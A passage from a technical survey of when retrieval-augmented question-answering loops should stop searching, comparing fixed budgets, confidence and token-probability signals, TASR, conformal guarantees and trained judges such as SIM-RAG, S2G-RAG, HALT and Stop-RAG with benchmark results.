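The weakness of a fixed number is that it is the same for every question. Alyobi, Eltahir and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *The Model Knows When to Stop*, in which a model reads a long text in chunks and has to decide when it has read enough. They hid one sentence containing the answer at a random place in each text. Always stopping after a quarter of the text missed that sentence on 56.4% of questions, because the sentence could be anywhere from the 1st chunk to the 21st.

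Even so, fixed budgets are hard to beat. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, compared a fixed limit on the length of a model's reasoning with a trained stopping rule. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the fixed limit saved 20.5% of the tokens on average and the trained rule 22.7%. With at most 5% of questions lost to early stopping, the trained rule saved 17.0 points more than the fixed limit on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, but 14.3 points less on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The study did not involve search, but in search too, an adaptive rule can beat a loop that always runs to its cap without beating a well-chosen fixed budget.

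### The model's stated confidence

Asking the model to rate its confidence takes one more line in the prompt and works with any model. The loop stops once the rating passes a threshold. This fails if the ratings hardly vary, or if they rise after a search whether or not the answer is right.

In *TASR*, Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues (2026) asked models for a rating from 1 to 5 with every answer, and 96.5% of the ratings were 5. On one model's calibration questions, every rating was a 5 by the fourth round. The researchers attribute this to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, since all three models behaved the same way, but they didn't test that explanation.

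Calibration can correct ratings that are too high, as long as they vary between answers. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), recalibration cut the ECE of confidence stated before any retrieval from 0.618 to 0.029 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar drop, from between 0.16 and 0.27 to at most 0.032. But calibration can't separate answers that received the same rating. In Kieback and colleagues' experiment, it turned a rating of 5 into a probability of about 0.57, the average accuracy of the answers with that rating. Such a score can have almost no calibration error and still be useless for deciding when to stop.

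Searching also inflates confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, looked at questions that a small Qwen model got wrong with and without search. On HotpotQA, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 0.859 without search, 0.911 when they prompted it to search, and 0.967 after they trained it to search. Giving a model a code interpreter for mathematics had the opposite effect. Xuan and colleagues suggest that noisy retrieved text makes a model overconfident, while running code gives it firm feedback.

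Larger commercial models have the same problem. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) found that turning on web search made four models more accurate but worse calibrated. Expected calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A calibration fitted to answers from memory therefore won't carry over to a search loop, so the designer has to fit it to answers the model gives after searching.

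The wording of the prompt matters too. When Kieback and colleagues asked for the rating before the answer, the share of 5s fell to 62.7%, and a threshold on calibrated confidence then beat a fixed budget of three rounds by 5.84 F1 points. But the new prompt also lowered answer F1 after five rounds from 69.4 to 63.8.

Some stronger models do well when asked directly whether they have enough information. In Alyobi and colleagues' hidden-sentence test, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B never stopped too early when they had to choose between "end" and "continue", and they read less than one extra chunk on average. Five smaller models stopped too early on 27.2% of questions when asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The test involves finding one hidden sentence, which is easier than recognising that a chain of facts is complete.

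### Token probabilities

Some models return the probability of each token they write, along with those of the leading alternatives. FLARE uses such probabilities to decide when to search, and they can also help decide when to stop. A common measure is the margin between the two most probable candidates for the first token of the answer:

$$g = \log p_1 - \log p_2.$$

In Kieback and colleagues' calibration data for a Qwen model, the average margin was 6.71 for right answers and 3.96 for wrong ones. A margin of 6.71 means the top token was about 820 times as probable as the runner-up, and 3.96 means about 52 times. The model strongly preferred one token even when it was wrong, though less strongly than when it was right.

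Kieback and colleagues say the margin separates right from wrong answers 40 times better than stated confidence does. That figure overstates the advantage because it compares raw differences on two unrelated scales. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, gives a fairer comparison. Always predicting the average accuracy scored 0.246, calibrated confidence 0.235 and the calibrated margin 0.199, where lower is better. The margin improved on the constant prediction by about four times as much as confidence did.

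Raw probabilities mean different things in different models. Gemma-4-31B had roughly twice the average margin of the other two models in the study, although it was the least accurate. Alyobi and colleagues found the same problem with a rule that required a stable answer and a confidence of at least 0.995. On a long-document test, the rule saved 50% of the tokens with Qwen3.5-397B but only 3% with Kimi K2.5, whose confidence was generally lower. Lowering the threshold to 0.92 saved 49% with Kimi without reducing its accuracy, but in the hidden-sentence test the lower threshold would have made Qwen3.5 stop too early on 24.8% of questions.

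Even a well-calibrated probability describes only the current answer, and a model can be briefly confident in a wrong one. Across the five smaller models, stopping on confidence alone ended the search too early on 10.4% of hidden-sentence questions. Also requiring that the answer had stopped changing reduced this to 3.7%.

### A repeated answer

Checking for a repeated answer only requires comparing two pieces of text. In Iter-RetGen, a stricter version of this check can save rounds without changing the result.

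Because Shao and colleagues used greedy decoding and kept earlier drafts and passages out of the prompt, each draft depends only on the question and the draft before it, as long as the retriever is also deterministic. Writing $R$ for the retriever,

$$a_{t+1} = f(a_t), \qquad f(a) = M\big(\text{prompt}(R(a \,\|\, Q),\, Q)\big).$$

Suppose that round $t$ produces exactly the same draft as the round before, so $a_t = a_{t-1}$. Then

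$$a_{t+1} = f(a_t) = f(a_{t-1}) = a_t.$$

The same step shows that $a_{t+2} = a_t$, and so on up to round $T$. Stopping at round $t$ therefore returns the same answer as running all $T$ rounds. That answer may still be wrong, but more rounds of the same loop can't correct it.

The drafts have to match in full, including the reasoning, because the next query includes the whole draft. Two drafts that both end in "3,677" but mention different arenas may retrieve different passages and lead to different answers.

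By the same argument, the system can stop before calling the model if a search returns the same list of passages as the previous round. If a draft matches one from several rounds earlier, the loop will keep repeating the same drafts, and the system can calculate which one round $T$ would return.

All of this depends on the same input always producing the same output. A live web search can return different pages each time, and a hosted model may vary slightly even with greedy decoding. Exact repeats may also take several rounds to appear. In Shao and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, accuracy kept shifting slightly up to round seven, so some drafts were still changing.

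The argument fails when each round adds passages to those already in the prompt. If $E_t$ is all the evidence collected so far, then $a_t = M(\text{prompt}(E_t, Q))$, and $E_{t+1}$ contains something that $E_t$ doesn't. A repeated answer then shows only that the latest passages didn't change the answer, and the next ones could still contain the missing fact.

An example from Dong and colleagues shows the same problem in a model's reasoning. They interrupted Qwen3-32B at seven points while it worked on a question about two people's ages and asked for its answer each time. It gave 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. The right answer is 109, but a rule that stopped at the first repeat would have returned 99.

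### TASR

TASR, the Training-Free Adaptive Stopping Rule that Kieback and colleagues published in June 2026, requires both a repeated answer and a minimum probability that the answer is right before it stops the search. In their tests, the retriever ranked the passages against the question once, and the system never wrote a new query. The model saw the top passage in round one, the top two in round two, and so on up to five, answering each time.

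Let $\tilde a_r$ be the answer in round $r$ after removing capitals, punctuation and articles, and let $p_r$ be the calibrated probability that it is right. The loop stops at the first round where

$$\tilde a_r = \tilde a_{r-1} \quad\text{and}\quad p_r > 0.25.$$

Round one has no earlier round to compare with, so every question takes at least two model calls. If the conditions are never met, the loop returns its answer from round five.

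To set up the calibration for a new model, the designer does the following.

1. Run all five rounds on 100 questions with known answers, recording the margin of each answer and whether it was right.
2. Take each round separately and sort its 100 answers by margin.
3. Merge neighbouring answers into groups until the share of right answers never falls as the margin rises. This is isotonic regression. The share in each group becomes the calibrated probability for margins in that range.
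4. Keep these five mappings fixed from then on.

Each round has its own mapping because the same score corresponds to a different accuracy once the model has more evidence. Among the Qwen model's answers with a confidence rating of 5, 44.2% were right in round one and 64.3% in round five. In a test over 18 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, one mapping shared by all rounds had a slightly better Brier score (0.192 against 0.195), but separate mappings gave higher F1 (59.0 against 57.9). The Brier score counts errors across all probabilities, but only those near its threshold affect a stopping rule. Kieback and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a calibration method by how well the resulting rule performs.

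A threshold of 0.25 is low, since it accepts answers that are more likely wrong than right. The decision to stop depends mostly on whether an answer repeats, and the threshold only blocks repeated answers that score below it. Without the threshold, about 3% of trajectories stopped on a repeated wrong answer before retrieving the needed paragraph. Adding the threshold let about half of those reach the right answer.

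#### The "Whale Nation" example

One HotpotQA question asks for the title of a 1979 film of a Shakespeare play in which the poet who wrote "Whale Nation" played a main character.

In round one, the model has only an article about the poet, Heathcote Williams. It answers "Titus Andronicus" with a calibrated probability of 0.30. A rule based on probability alone would stop here and return the wrong answer.

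Round two adds the article on the 1979 film *The Tempest*. The model changes its answer to "The Tempest", and the probability rises to 0.81. Because the answer changed, the loop continues. In round three, the model repeats "The Tempest" with a probability of 0.80, and the loop stops with the right answer after three calls instead of five.

#### Results

Kieback and colleagues designed the rule using three open models of 24 to 31 billion parameters (Qwen 3.6, Devstral Small 2 and Gemma 4). The main test used HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA with the ten paragraphs supplied for each question. They then tested the rule on larger collections and with Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. The figures below are F1 scores, with TASR's average number of calls in brackets.

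| Test | Three rounds | TASR | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, supplied paragraphs | 53.98 | 57.40 (3.13) | 60.52 |
| Three models, open-domain search with BM25 | 54.33 | 55.01 (2.98) | 56.05 |
| Nemotron, HotpotQA, supplied paragraphs | 67.20 | 68.01 (2.64) | 70.28 |
| Nemotron, 2WikiMultihopQA, supplied paragraphs | 54.91 | 53.90 (2.74) | 60.80 |
| Nemotron, TriviaQA, dense retrieval | 72.85 | 75.33 (2.52) | 74.73 |

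In the main test, TASR kept 94.8% of the five-round score with 62.6% of the calls, an average of 3.13. Giving a random 6.5% of questions five rounds and the rest three would use the same average number of calls but score only about 54.4, so TASR gained about three points by choosing which questions got more rounds. An oracle that stopped at the earliest right answer scored 65.26 with 1.61 calls, so a stopping rule could still be much better than TASR.

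Most of TASR's gain over three fixed rounds came from Gemma, which improved by 8.59 points, compared with 1.46 for Qwen and 0.23 for Devstral. The largest single gain, 10.33 points for Gemma on 2WikiMultihopQA, took an average of 4.10 calls, so some of it came from running more rounds. Running a fixed four rounds for Gemma and three for the others might have achieved much of the benefit, but Kieback and colleagues didn't test four rounds.

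The open-domain gain was only 0.68 points, and the improvement was statistically significant in one of the nine combinations of model and test set. With dense retrieval, it was significant in two of the nine. No combination did significantly worse than three fixed rounds, but with 300 questions per combination, a loss of one or two points could easily go undetected.

The same rule and threshold carried over to Nemotron with a new calibration on 100 questions. Its scores on eight tests ranged from 1.01 points below three fixed rounds to 2.49 above, usually with fewer than three calls. But matching three rounds is a weak result on 2WikiMultihopQA, where three are too few and the rule scored 6.9 points less than five rounds did. Some questions in that set need four paragraphs, and an answer can easily repeat before the last one is retrieved.

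#### The search over 381 rules

Kieback and colleagues arrived at TASR by testing 381 rules on HotpotQA with the Qwen model. They began with eight signals, including the repeated answer, stated confidence, word overlap between new and old passages, BM25 scores, and a second model's judgement of whether the evidence supported the answer. They tried every non-empty combination of these signals, letting any signal in the combination stop the loop, which gives $2^8 - 1 = 255$ rules. Another 63 rules used the prompt that asks for confidence first, and the last 63 added the token margin.

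Only two of the first 318 rules significantly beat three fixed rounds. One used only the repeated answer, with the standard prompt, and the other used only stated confidence, with the confidence-first prompt.

Joining signals with "or" failed because any one of them could end the search. After tuning, each signal indicated a stop in about half of all rounds. If two such signals are independent, at least one indicates a stop in $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$ of rounds, and with three it is 87.5%, so the loop often ends before it retrieves the needed evidence. Adding a re-ranker's score this way cut F1 by 4 to 14 points, because the score measures whether a passage is on topic. The top passage nearly always is, so the loop stopped in round one whether or not the answer was right. With "and", the loop stops only when every signal indicates a stop.

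Testing so many rules on one setting makes it likely that some will do well by chance. The better evidence for TASR comes from the other 31 combinations of model, retriever and collection, where Kieback and colleagues kept the rule fixed. The gains there were mostly small for models other than Gemma.

#### Where it applies

TASR needs token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It also needs short answers in a fixed format, because the first token gives little indication of whether a whole paragraph is right. The calibration uses exact match, so a task scored differently needs a new calibration.

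The lack of rewritten queries matters most for the loops discussed earlier. In Iter-RetGen, a new query can replace all the passages at once, which may change the meaning of both a repeated short answer and a given margin. TASR may still work there, but Kieback and colleagues leave testing this, and comparing TASR with trained stopping rules, to future work.

### Stopping with a statistical guarantee

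The thresholds described so far come with no guarantee about how often the loop will stop wrongly. In *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide one using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses questions with known answers to decide how many candidate answers to keep. Their method, MiCP, returns a set of answers instead of one.

In each round, the model writes 15 answers to the same prompt with some randomness, and the system groups those that mean the same thing. If $f_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$, the normalised entropy is

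$$\text{NE} = -\frac{1}{\log 15}\sum_j f_j \log f_j.$$

The normalized entropy is 0 when all 15 answers agree and 1 when all of them differ. A split of 12, 2 and 1 gives about 0.23. Low entropy is a reason to stop, and the calibration questions determine how low it has to be.

**Setting the stopping thresholds.** For each round, Zhou and colleagues take the calibration questions that are still running and whose right answer hasn't yet appeared in any sample. Stopping on one of these would be a mistake. They set the entropy threshold so that only a small share $\alpha_t$ of them would stop. The shares can differ between rounds, within a total limit:

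$$\sum_t (1 - c_t)\,\alpha_t \le (1 - c)\,\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the overall error rate the designer accepts, $c_t$ is the share of questions still running in round $t$ that the model can already answer, and $c$ is the share of all questions whose right answer appears in some round. A search over possible allocations, run on a separate set of questions, balances the number of rounds against the quality of the stopping decisions.

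**Choosing which answers to return.** A second threshold removes answers that appeared too rarely. Zhou and colleagues set it to remove the right answer on at most a share $\alpha$ of the calibration questions where that answer had appeared. If the loop reaches its last round, the system also adds "Can't Answer" to the answers it returns.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 10% and the right answer appears in some round for 60% of questions. Stopping too early can then cause errors on at most 4% of all questions, and removing rare answers can cause errors on at most 6%, which add up to the permitted 10%.

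The method guarantees that, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, the returned set contains the right answer if the model would have sampled it in any round, and "Can't Answer" if it wouldn't. In the example, the guarantee could hold even if the returned set contained the right answer for only half of all questions, because the set only has to contain "Can't Answer" when the model or retriever never finds the right answer.

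It also assumes exchangeability, meaning that new questions and calibration questions behave as if drawn at random from the same pool. A new document collection or a different kind of user can break this assumption. The guarantee holds only on average, so a system could do better than promised on easy questions and worse on hard ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested three models on five datasets, and coverage was at or above the target in nearly all cases. The reduction in rounds varied widely. With Qwen3.5-9B, the average fell from 3 to 2.56 on HotpotQA and to 1.78 on 2WikiMultihopQA, but with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions it didn't fall.

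The method needs a lot of labeled data and computation for what it saves. It used 300 questions with known answers for calibration and another 300 for choosing the allocation. It samples 15 answers per round and averages 2.56 rounds, or about 38 sampled answers per question, although the samples in a round can share the work of reading the prompt. The returned sets can also be too large to use. With Qwen3.5-9B, they averaged about 11 answers on HotpotQA and 43 on MuSiQue.

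A builder who wants a single answer may prefer to limit how many right answers early stopping costs. Dong and colleagues do this for reasoning models. They define the risk $R$ as the share of questions that the full process answers correctly but the shortened one doesn't. The loss in accuracy is then

$$A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{stopped}} = R - P(\text{full wrong, stopped right}) \le R.$$

They check each candidate rule on held-out questions with Learn-then-Test, a procedure that certifies at a chosen confidence level that $R$ is below a limit. They then use the passing rule that uses the least computation, which may be a fixed budget. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) uses similar risk control to set confidence thresholds for ending a model's reasoning. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* describes a method that limits the probability of stopping too early on well-posed questions.

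The same idea would suit a search loop, with the full search budget as the reference, but its guarantee also depends on new questions staying similar to those used for calibration. When Dong and colleagues applied rules calibrated on one task to another, the rules exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 task pairs. Recalibrating on the new task brought every pair back under the limit.

### Which rule to try first

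A builder should start with a fixed number of rounds, choosing the number that works best on questions from the intended use. For Iter-RetGen with two-hop questions, that will often be two. If the number is larger and the loop is deterministic, it is worth adding a check that stops the loop when passages or drafts repeat, because the check needs no threshold and can't change the result.

TASR is a good next step for short answers if token probabilities are available and the logged answers to some questions settle early while others improve in later rounds. It needs about 100 labelled questions and should be compared with both the full budget and a fixed budget that uses the same average number of calls. On questions with three or four hops, requiring a minimum number of rounds may prevent some early stops, but this also needs testing.

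When token probabilities are unavailable, the easiest option is to let a capable model decide whether to "end" or "continue", as long as the builder checks how often it stops before the evidence is complete. A numerical confidence rating is worth using only if the ratings vary after searching. Statistical certification makes sense when a wrong stop would have serious consequences and the builder has several hundred labelled questions and can get more whenever the workload changes.

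## Training a judge to decide when to stop

The stopping rules described so far use either the answering model's probabilities or whether its answer repeats. A designer can instead train a judge, usually a much smaller model, on logged trajectories. The judge only scores the current state. Most judges learn from thousands of labelled examples, so they take more setting up than TASR, which needed about 100 labelled questions per model.

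The designer also has to choose what the judge predicts. The judge can learn to predict whether the evidence is enough to answer the question, whether it covers each needed fact, or whether more searching would improve the answer. The correct predictions can differ. For example, if the evidence isn't enough but the collection has no more relevant documents, another search won't help.

### Two forerunners

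In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained the answering model to judge whether it needs to search. GPT-4 first labelled 4,000 to 20,000 examples for each of four verdicts: whether a search would help, whether a passage is relevant, whether the passage supports what the model wrote, and how useful the response is. A critic trained on these labels then added verdicts to a large set of example texts, and the answering model learned to write the verdicts along with its prose. Before each sentence, the finished model gives a probability that a search would help, and the system searches if that probability passes a threshold. This method requires retraining the answering model, which rules out most commercial models.

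Adaptive-RAG, from 2024, uses a separate classifier that reads only the question. According to Yang, Zeng and colleagues (*Knowing You Don't Know*, 2025), the classifier sorts questions into three levels of difficulty. Easy questions get no search, medium ones get a single search, and hard ones go to IRCoT. Park and colleagues point out that the classifier chooses before the loop starts, so the search results can't change its choice.

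### Whether the evidence is enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines enough evidence so that a model can check for it without knowing the right answer. A question has sufficient context if and only if the information in the retrieved text makes some answer plausible. "Plausible" here means that it could be an answer, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. A text that states a wrong answer can therefore count as sufficient.

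The text also has to connect its facts. A text that says Bob's mother was born in New York is sufficient for finding Bob's birthplace only if it also says that all her children were born there. A text that supports several answers is insufficient unless it gives a way to choose between them.

Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example instead of training a new judge. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately hard cases. Checking whether the reference answer appears in the text agreed on 81%, but that method requires having the answer already.

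Two of their findings show problems with using such a verdict as a stopping rule. First, strong models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the text contained one fact and the model supplied the rest from its training. A loop that stops only when the context is sufficient would keep searching on many questions the model could already answer.

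Second, the rater labeled the context insufficient for 55.4% of the sampled MuSiQue questions, even though the version used supplies supporting paragraphs for every question. Raising the text length limit made almost no difference. A loop could read all of those paragraphs and still have its context rated insufficient on more than half the questions.

Joren and colleagues used the verdicts to decide when a model should decline to answer. They also suggested using them in a retrieval loop, but didn't test this. They combined the verdict with the model's confidence in a small regression model, which helped because neither signal was reliable alone. This raised the share of given answers that were correct, with maximum gains of 2 to 10% depending on the answering model.

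#### SIM-RAG

Yang and colleagues built SIM-RAG to make this decision inside a loop. People rarely label intermediate states, and a label that suits one model may not suit another that remembers different facts. The system therefore creates its own labels by practising on questions with known answers:

1. The answering model writes an answer and a rationale from the text retrieved so far. In the first round there is no text.
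2. The system labels the state "accept" if the answer matches the reference and "reject" if it doesn't.
3. In either case, the model writes a query, the system adds the results to the text, and the process repeats up to a set number of rounds.

With $N$ questions and $T$ rounds, this gives $N \times T$ labelled states. A critic learns to predict the label from the question, the retrieved text, the answer and the rationale. In use, the system returns the answer if the critic predicts "accept" and searches again if it predicts "reject".

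These labels record only whether an answer was right, so a lucky guess gets the same "accept" as an answer well supported by evidence. The advantage is that the critic can also learn to accept answers the model gives from memory, before any search.

The critics were Flan-T5 models with 783 million and 2.85 billion parameters. Judging an answer seems to be easier than producing one. When trained to answer HotpotQA questions directly, the smaller model scored only 14.7% exact match, but it worked as a critic for GPT-4. When GPT-4 was its own critic, results were similar to those with the trained critics on TriviaQA but clearly worse on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 accepted too many wrong answers.

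With GPT-4 answering the questions, SIM-RAG with the larger critic scored 39.8 exact match on HotpotQA, compared with 35.7 for a single search. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the scores were 46.1 and 28.7. SIM-RAG used several searches as well as a critic, so these comparisons don't isolate the value of stopping at the right time.

Comparing the critic with an oracle that can see the right answers gives a better idea of its quality. On 500 HotpotQA questions with up to six rounds, SIM-RAG with the smaller critic scored about 30, up from 20 without retrieval. With the oracle, it would have scored 47.2. The trained critic therefore achieved little more than a third of the possible gain, although part of the oracle's score comes from accepting lucky guesses.

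#### S2G-RAG

A "reject" from SIM-RAG's critic doesn't indicate what to search for next. Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *S2G-RAG*, had their judge list the missing information as well. The judge reads only the question and the evidence collected so far, without a draft answer, and returns "sufficient" or "insufficient". If the evidence is insufficient, it adds one or more gap items, each with four fields:

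- the **category**, such as a linking entity, an attribute or a relation
- the **target**, meaning the person or thing that the missing fact is about
- the **slot**, a short name for the missing fact
- a **description** in a few words

The system forms the next query by adding the target and slot of the first gap item to the original question. It retrieves six documents, and a language model picks out useful sentences by number, so it can't reword them. The system adds those sentences to the evidence and calls the judge again. The answering model runs only once, after the judge approves the evidence or the loop reaches its cap of four searches.

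One HotpotQA question asks for the name of a person who killed as many as 60 patients, received three life terms, and was testified against by Fredric Rieders. The judge's first gap item has "Fredric Rieders" as its target and "testified against" as its slot. The first search finds an article that names Michael Swango. The next gap item is Swango's sentence, and the second search confirms the three life terms. The judge then returns "sufficient", and the model answers correctly.

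To get training data, Li and colleagues ran the loop to its cap with an untrained judge and saved the evidence after each search. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each saved state as sufficient or insufficient, with instructions to use only the evidence. The researchers removed states whose labels clearly conflicted with the dataset's list of supporting documents. The remaining 2,804 states, about half of them labelled sufficient, were enough to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge.

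The table shows exact match with Llama 3 8B as the answering model. All the methods that search use BM25.

| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 55.7 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| IRCoT | 56.9 | 28.6 | 23.5 |
| SIM-RAG | 70.7 | 32.7 | 34.1 |
| S2G-RAG | 72.0 | 43.3 | 41.7 |

The lead over SIM-RAG is large on the two multi-hop sets. But the SIM-RAG scores match those Yang and colleagues had already published, so the two systems may differ in their prompts and in how many documents they retrieve.

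Better stopping probably accounts for only part of the lead. Removing the judge lowered the HotpotQA score from 43.3 to 27.5, but it also removed the gap items that form the queries. An untrained judge with the same output format scored 39.2, so training added about four points. Adding whole documents to the evidence instead of selected sentences lowered the score to 39.5. Li and colleagues didn't test a version that kept the gap items but always ran four searches, which would have shown how much the decision to stop contributed.

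The judge's mistakes more often led to too much searching than too little. In 31.6% of HotpotQA cases, it returned "insufficient" when the system had retrieved every supporting document, and in 6.4% it approved the evidence when at least one was missing. Some of the "insufficient" verdicts may have been correct, because the judge saw only sentences extracted from the documents, which may have left out the needed fact.

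The instruction to ignore memory can also cause an unnecessary search. No evidence has been retrieved at the start, so a judge that follows the instruction will always trigger at least one search, even when the answering model could answer correctly without it.

An "insufficient" verdict can also be correct without leading to a correct answer. One question asked for a historic district near a village in Philipstown, New York. The judge correctly found the evidence insufficient in every round, but the searches never retrieved the right article. When the system reached the limit on rounds, it had to answer anyway and named the wrong district. Returning "I don't know" based on the judge's last verdict would have been better.

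### Whether each needed fact is covered

A single verdict on all the evidence can miss a gap when one fact is very well supported. In HALT, which Roh and Han published in August 2026, the judge checks each fact separately. Before the search begins, the system has a list of claims $c_1, \dots, c_K$, each describing the evidence needed for one hop. After each search, the judge compares every claim with every newly retrieved sentence and gives the pair one of three labels:

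- **Match**: the sentence establishes the claim.
- **Partial**: the sentence is on the right topic but doesn't establish the claim.
- **Null**: the sentence doesn't support the claim.

Each claim keeps the best label it has received so far. If $E_i$ is all the evidence after search $i$ and $J$ is the judge, then

$$y_k^{(i)} = \max_{e \in E_i} J(c_k, e), \qquad \text{match} > \text{partial} > \text{null}.$$

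The loop stops after the first search that leaves every claim labeled "match". Roh and Han also tried stopping as soon as any one claim matched. That rule would have ended the loop after the first search on 77% of HotpotQA questions, usually too soon for a question that needs two facts.

The training labels were generated automatically from HotpotQA, whose annotations mark the sentences that support each answer. A marked sentence is labelled a match for its own claim, another sentence from the same article is labelled partial, and a sentence from a distractor is labelled null. The judge, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, was trained on 9,626 of these claim-sentence pairs and then labelled unseen pairs correctly about 95% of the time. It did almost as well on pairs from 2WikiMultihopQA without further training.

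#### Gold claims and generated claims

The results depend heavily on where the claims come from. Gold claims come from the dataset's annotations and include the supporting sentences. For the Lost Gravity question, they would include the facts that Mack Rides built the coaster and that the company is German. A working system can't have such claims, because writing them requires knowing the answer. Generated claims come from a language model given only the question, so they can specify only that the evidence should include the manufacturer's name and country.

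The main test used Self-Ask with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, limited to eight loops. The agent searched the small pool of paragraphs supplied with each question, and it reached the loop limit on 78% to 88% of questions. The table shows exact match, with the average number of loops in brackets.

| Test set | Agent alone | HALT, gold claims | HALT, generated claims | Always 3 loops | Always 5 loops |
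|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 30.6 (5.71) | 29.7 (3.15) | 30.5 (4.69) | 29.4 | 30.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 18.2 (5.52) | 19.9 (3.46) | 18.5 (4.56) | 18.4 | 18.7 |
| MuSiQue | 7.6 (5.52) | 8.6 (4.47) | 7.5 (5.40) | 6.6 | 7.6 |

The MuSiQue score with gold claims leaves out 115 questions that had no usable claims. On the remaining questions, the agent alone scored 8.3.

Gold claims cut the number of loops by 45% on HotpotQA, 37% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 20% on MuSiQue. With generated claims, the cuts were 18%, 17% and 2%. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. Roh and Han could rule out a drop in accuracy of two points or more for all three test sets with generated claims, but not for HotpotQA with gold claims.

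The fixed budgets in the last two columns are a tougher comparison for HALT. On 2WikiMultihopQA, an agent that always ran three loops scored about the same as HALT with generated claims, which used 4.56 loops. On HotpotQA, three loops scored nearly as well as HALT with gold claims. Choosing the stopping point separately for each question had a clear advantage only on 2WikiMultihopQA with gold claims. HALT saved many loops compared with an agent that ran to its limit, but lowering the limit would also save many loops.

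When the generated claims were so poor that none of their entities matched a needed article, HALT never stopped the loop, so the system ran unnecessary searches but didn't answer early. The claims stay fixed during the search. Rewriting them after each search to include new evidence, such as the name Mack Rides, could make them more like gold claims, but Roh and Han left this for future work.

#### Making an agent search longer

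The same check can find loops that stop too early. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the Self-Ask agent nearly always stopped on its own, and HALT with gold claims cut only 6% to 9% of its loops. But the agent stopped before the evidence matched every gold claim on 51% of HotpotQA questions, 64% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 79% of MuSiQue questions.

Roh and Han took the 511 HotpotQA questions in this group and made the agent continue until the evidence matched every claim or the agent reached eight loops. Exact match rose from 0.162 to 0.323. It rose by 26.2 points on the 290 questions where the evidence eventually matched every claim, but by only 2.7 points on the rest.

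Most of this gain came from searching more. Running all 511 questions for the full eight loops scored 0.311, so stopping once the claims matched added only 1.2 points, or about six questions, and used fewer searches. HALT was more useful for finding the questions that needed more searching. Searching further on only those questions raised exact match over the whole HotpotQA test by 8.2 points with gold claims and 7.1 with generated ones. On the other two sets, the gains were between 2.7 and 4.3 points.

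#### Open collections and cost

HALT stops much less often when the agent has to search all of Wikipedia. On HotpotQA with gold claims, it stopped the loop on 6.4% of questions, down from 67.6%, because the agent seldom found all the evidence. It saved only 4% of the loops. Exact match was 39.1 on the questions where it stopped, compared with 10.9 over the whole set. A system could return or withhold an answer depending on whether HALT stopped, although a working version would have to rely on generated claims instead of gold ones.

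HALT made 9 to 14 judge calls per question on average and processed 5,000 to 8,500 more tokens than it saved. It still saved time, because the judge can check pairs in batches, while each search loop required slow text generation. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the average time fell from 47.4 seconds to 40.6 with generated claims and 30.9 with gold ones. An operator who pays by the token for the judge could still pay more overall.

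### Whether continuing will pay

Park and colleagues trained Stop-RAG to estimate directly what another search will achieve, which neither kind of evidence check predicts. For each state, their judge estimates the expected score from stopping now and the expected score from continuing and then stopping at the best later point. The second is the value of continuing in the recursion described earlier.

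To find out what would happen at every possible stopping point, Park and colleagues ran the loop to its limit of ten rounds on every training question. After each round, they had the model write eight answers from the evidence at that point and averaged their F1 scores. Each run therefore shows the result of stopping after each round, and the judge can learn from these records without running any searches during training.

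#### The learning targets

Let $r_t$ be the average score of the eight answers after round $t$. The target for the value of stopping is $r_t$. The simplest target for the value of continuing is the best score later in the same trajectory:

$$G_t = \max\{r_{t+1}, \dots, r_T\}.$$

This can be noisy, since one trajectory may find a useful passage by luck. The judge's own estimates are steadier, because they average over many similar states, but they are poor early in training. Park and colleagues combine the two. Let $\hat u_t$ and $\hat v_t$ be the judge's current estimates for stopping and continuing. A target that looks $n$ rounds ahead uses recorded scores for the rounds in between and the judge's estimates for the last one:

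$$G_t^{(n)} = \max\{r_{t+1}, \dots, r_{t+n-1},\, \hat u_{t+n},\, \hat v_{t+n}\}.$$

The final target is a weighted average of all these look-aheads:

$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{T-t-1} \lambda^{n-1} G_t^{(n)} + \lambda^{T-t-1} G_t.$$

The target uses only the recorded scores when $\lambda = 1$ and only the judge's estimates for the next round when $\lambda = 0$. Training starts with $\lambda = 1$ and gradually lowers it to 0.1, so the target depends more on the judge's estimates as they improve.

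Suppose a loop has three rounds. After the first, two of the eight answers are exactly right and the rest share no words with the reference, so $r_1 = 0.25$. The second round finds only a linking name, and $r_2$ is also 0.25. The third finds the answer, and six of the eight are right, so $r_3 = 0.75$. After round one, the target for stopping is 0.25. From the recorded scores alone, the target for continuing is 0.75. Suppose the half-trained judge's estimates for the state after round two are 0.30 for stopping and 0.55 for continuing. Looking one round ahead then gives 0.55, and the combined target is

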